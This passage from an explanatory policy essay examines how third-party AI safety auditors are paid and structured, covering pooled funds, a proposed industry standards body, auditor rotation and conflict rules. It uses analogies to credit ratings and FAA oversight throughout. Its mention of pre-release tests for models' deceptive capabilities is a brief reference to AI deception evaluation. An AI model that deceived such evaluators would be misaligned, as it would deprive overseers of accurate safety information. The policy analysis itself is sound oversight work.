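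This would end shopping, and no assessor could lose its income by offending one developer. Developers as a group could still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions are voluntary, several large contributors who disliked a series of verdicts could threaten to leave, so a compulsory levy would protect assessors better.

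The amount auditors are paid also matters. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 that their formula would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture alone implies spending of at least $200 million a year. If a fund paid much less than developers do, it might get honest assessors who could not afford to do a thorough job. Fees too low for thorough work were part of the problem with pollution audits in Gujarat before the trial.

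Congress considered assigning rating agencies in a similar way. In 2010, while debating the Dodd-Frank Act, the Senate voted for a board that would have chosen which agency gave each structured product its first rating. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea, and nobody ever set up the board, so there is no evidence of how assignment would have worked for ratings. The episode shows that a reform can win a Senate vote soon after a crisis and still be dropped during the study that follows.

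An agency that is assigned work automatically has less reason to please clients but also less reason to work hard. The Gujarat trial dealt with this through random repeat checks and a bonus for accuracy. An AI fund could do the same for tests that a second team can repeat within days, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. If the second team repeated one evaluation in five and detected half of the skewed ones it repeated, each skewed evaluation would have a 10% chance of being caught. An assessor who skewed ten evaluations would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being caught at least once. Repeat checks would help much less with forecasts of whether a model will cause a catastrophe, since a second team can only offer another forecast.

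In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want neutral sources, not AI companies, to fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers could pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, for instance the research organisation RAND together with a civil-rights group. They also want developers to commit money and access together for several years at a time, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

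Separating standard-setting from testing is a good idea, because a loose standard, such as a CDO model designed to meet commercial goals, is harder to detect than a biased verdict. But industry can influence a standard without paying for it. California's SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on its standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. That may be the only way to get enough expertise. Rivals have some reason to expose each other's weaknesses, but they also share an interest in a standard that all of them can pass.

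### One standards body for the whole industry

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American standards body on 14 July 2026. Under the plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

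A single testing body would end shopping because developers would have no other tester to choose. If contributions were compulsory, no company could punish the body by taking its fees elsewhere. But the industry as a whole might still want easy tests, and Nguyen and colleagues name issuer-pays ratings as the closest analogy to companies that fund their own evaluators. FINRA's board has more public governors than industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests gradually change and pull the board away from public priorities.

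FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, which suggests that this worry is justified even where the examined company pays nothing. An AI standards body that could block a release would face more pressure than today's evaluators do, because its verdict would matter far more to the developer. That is a reason to protect its staff from their own managers as well as from the companies, but not to deny it the power.

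The 30-day limit could also cause honest errors, since by one tester's account some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find. A test shortly before release would come too late to catch risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act covers these risks, so licensed IVOs would see more of them than Hassabis's body would.

### Rules for auditors whom developers still pay

Lawmakers can also let developers keep paying their auditors but restrict the relationship between them. Besides the IVO, the FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. This requirement would extend to smaller companies, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The developer could pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result.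 The auditor would have to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, and a named lead auditor would sign the report.

The ban on fees that depend on the result would have changed the rating agencies' usual practice. But an auditor paid a fixed fee may still want next year's contract, and may do less work if nobody checks its effort, as the model by Bolton and colleagues predicts.

Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating auditors, which would reduce the value of next year's contract. An auditor in its final year with a developer has no more fees to lose there, although it may still want to seem agreeable to the next developer. But each new auditor must learn how the company works, and it is easier to mislead until it does. Several auditors could serve overlapping terms so that one always had some experience with the company, but this would cost more and might require more qualified people than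 the field has.

Auditors may also hope for a job with the developer. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply the day after they finish. A longer ban might discourage talented people from becoming auditors, since AI companies pay so well, but the final rule does very little to reduce the incentive to be lenient.

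AB 1405 does more to address pressure from inside the audit firm. It bans firms from retaliating against employees for specified whistleblowing. It also bans them from auditing a company if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. From 2029 it requires auditors to register with the state, which can investigate complaints and remove offenders from the register. Boeing's surveys suggest a rule against retaliation is worth having, although employees may struggle to prove a breach.

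### The measurements that auditors still lack

None of these arrangements specifies how an auditor should measure the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Nguyen and colleagues add that models outgrow existing tests, that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate can become outdated when a developer changes the model. They recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day.

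Expertise is also scarce, and many of the experts work for the companies that need auditing. A public fund could hire people away from developers if it paid enough, but it could not quickly train many more. S&P's inaccurate ratings after 2007 suggest that skill recovers slowly, even after the temptation to please clients has faded.

Shared testing tools would make results easier to compare, but they could also make auditors repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose two auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If they rely on the same tests and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), by the formula that Coval and colleagues used for bonds. A second firm's audit is then much less reassuring than it seems, as a second AAA rating was for CDOs. A fund could reduce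 this risk by paying some auditors to develop their own methods, though their results would be harder to compare.

Until measurement improves, Nguyen and colleagues want a standards body to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Who pays the auditor still matters, because a cautious verdict is less useful to a developer than a confident one. A rating agency that admitted more uncertainty than its rivals would probably have lost business for the same reason. A fund that assigns the work could accept "we don't know" as an answer without penalizing the auditor.
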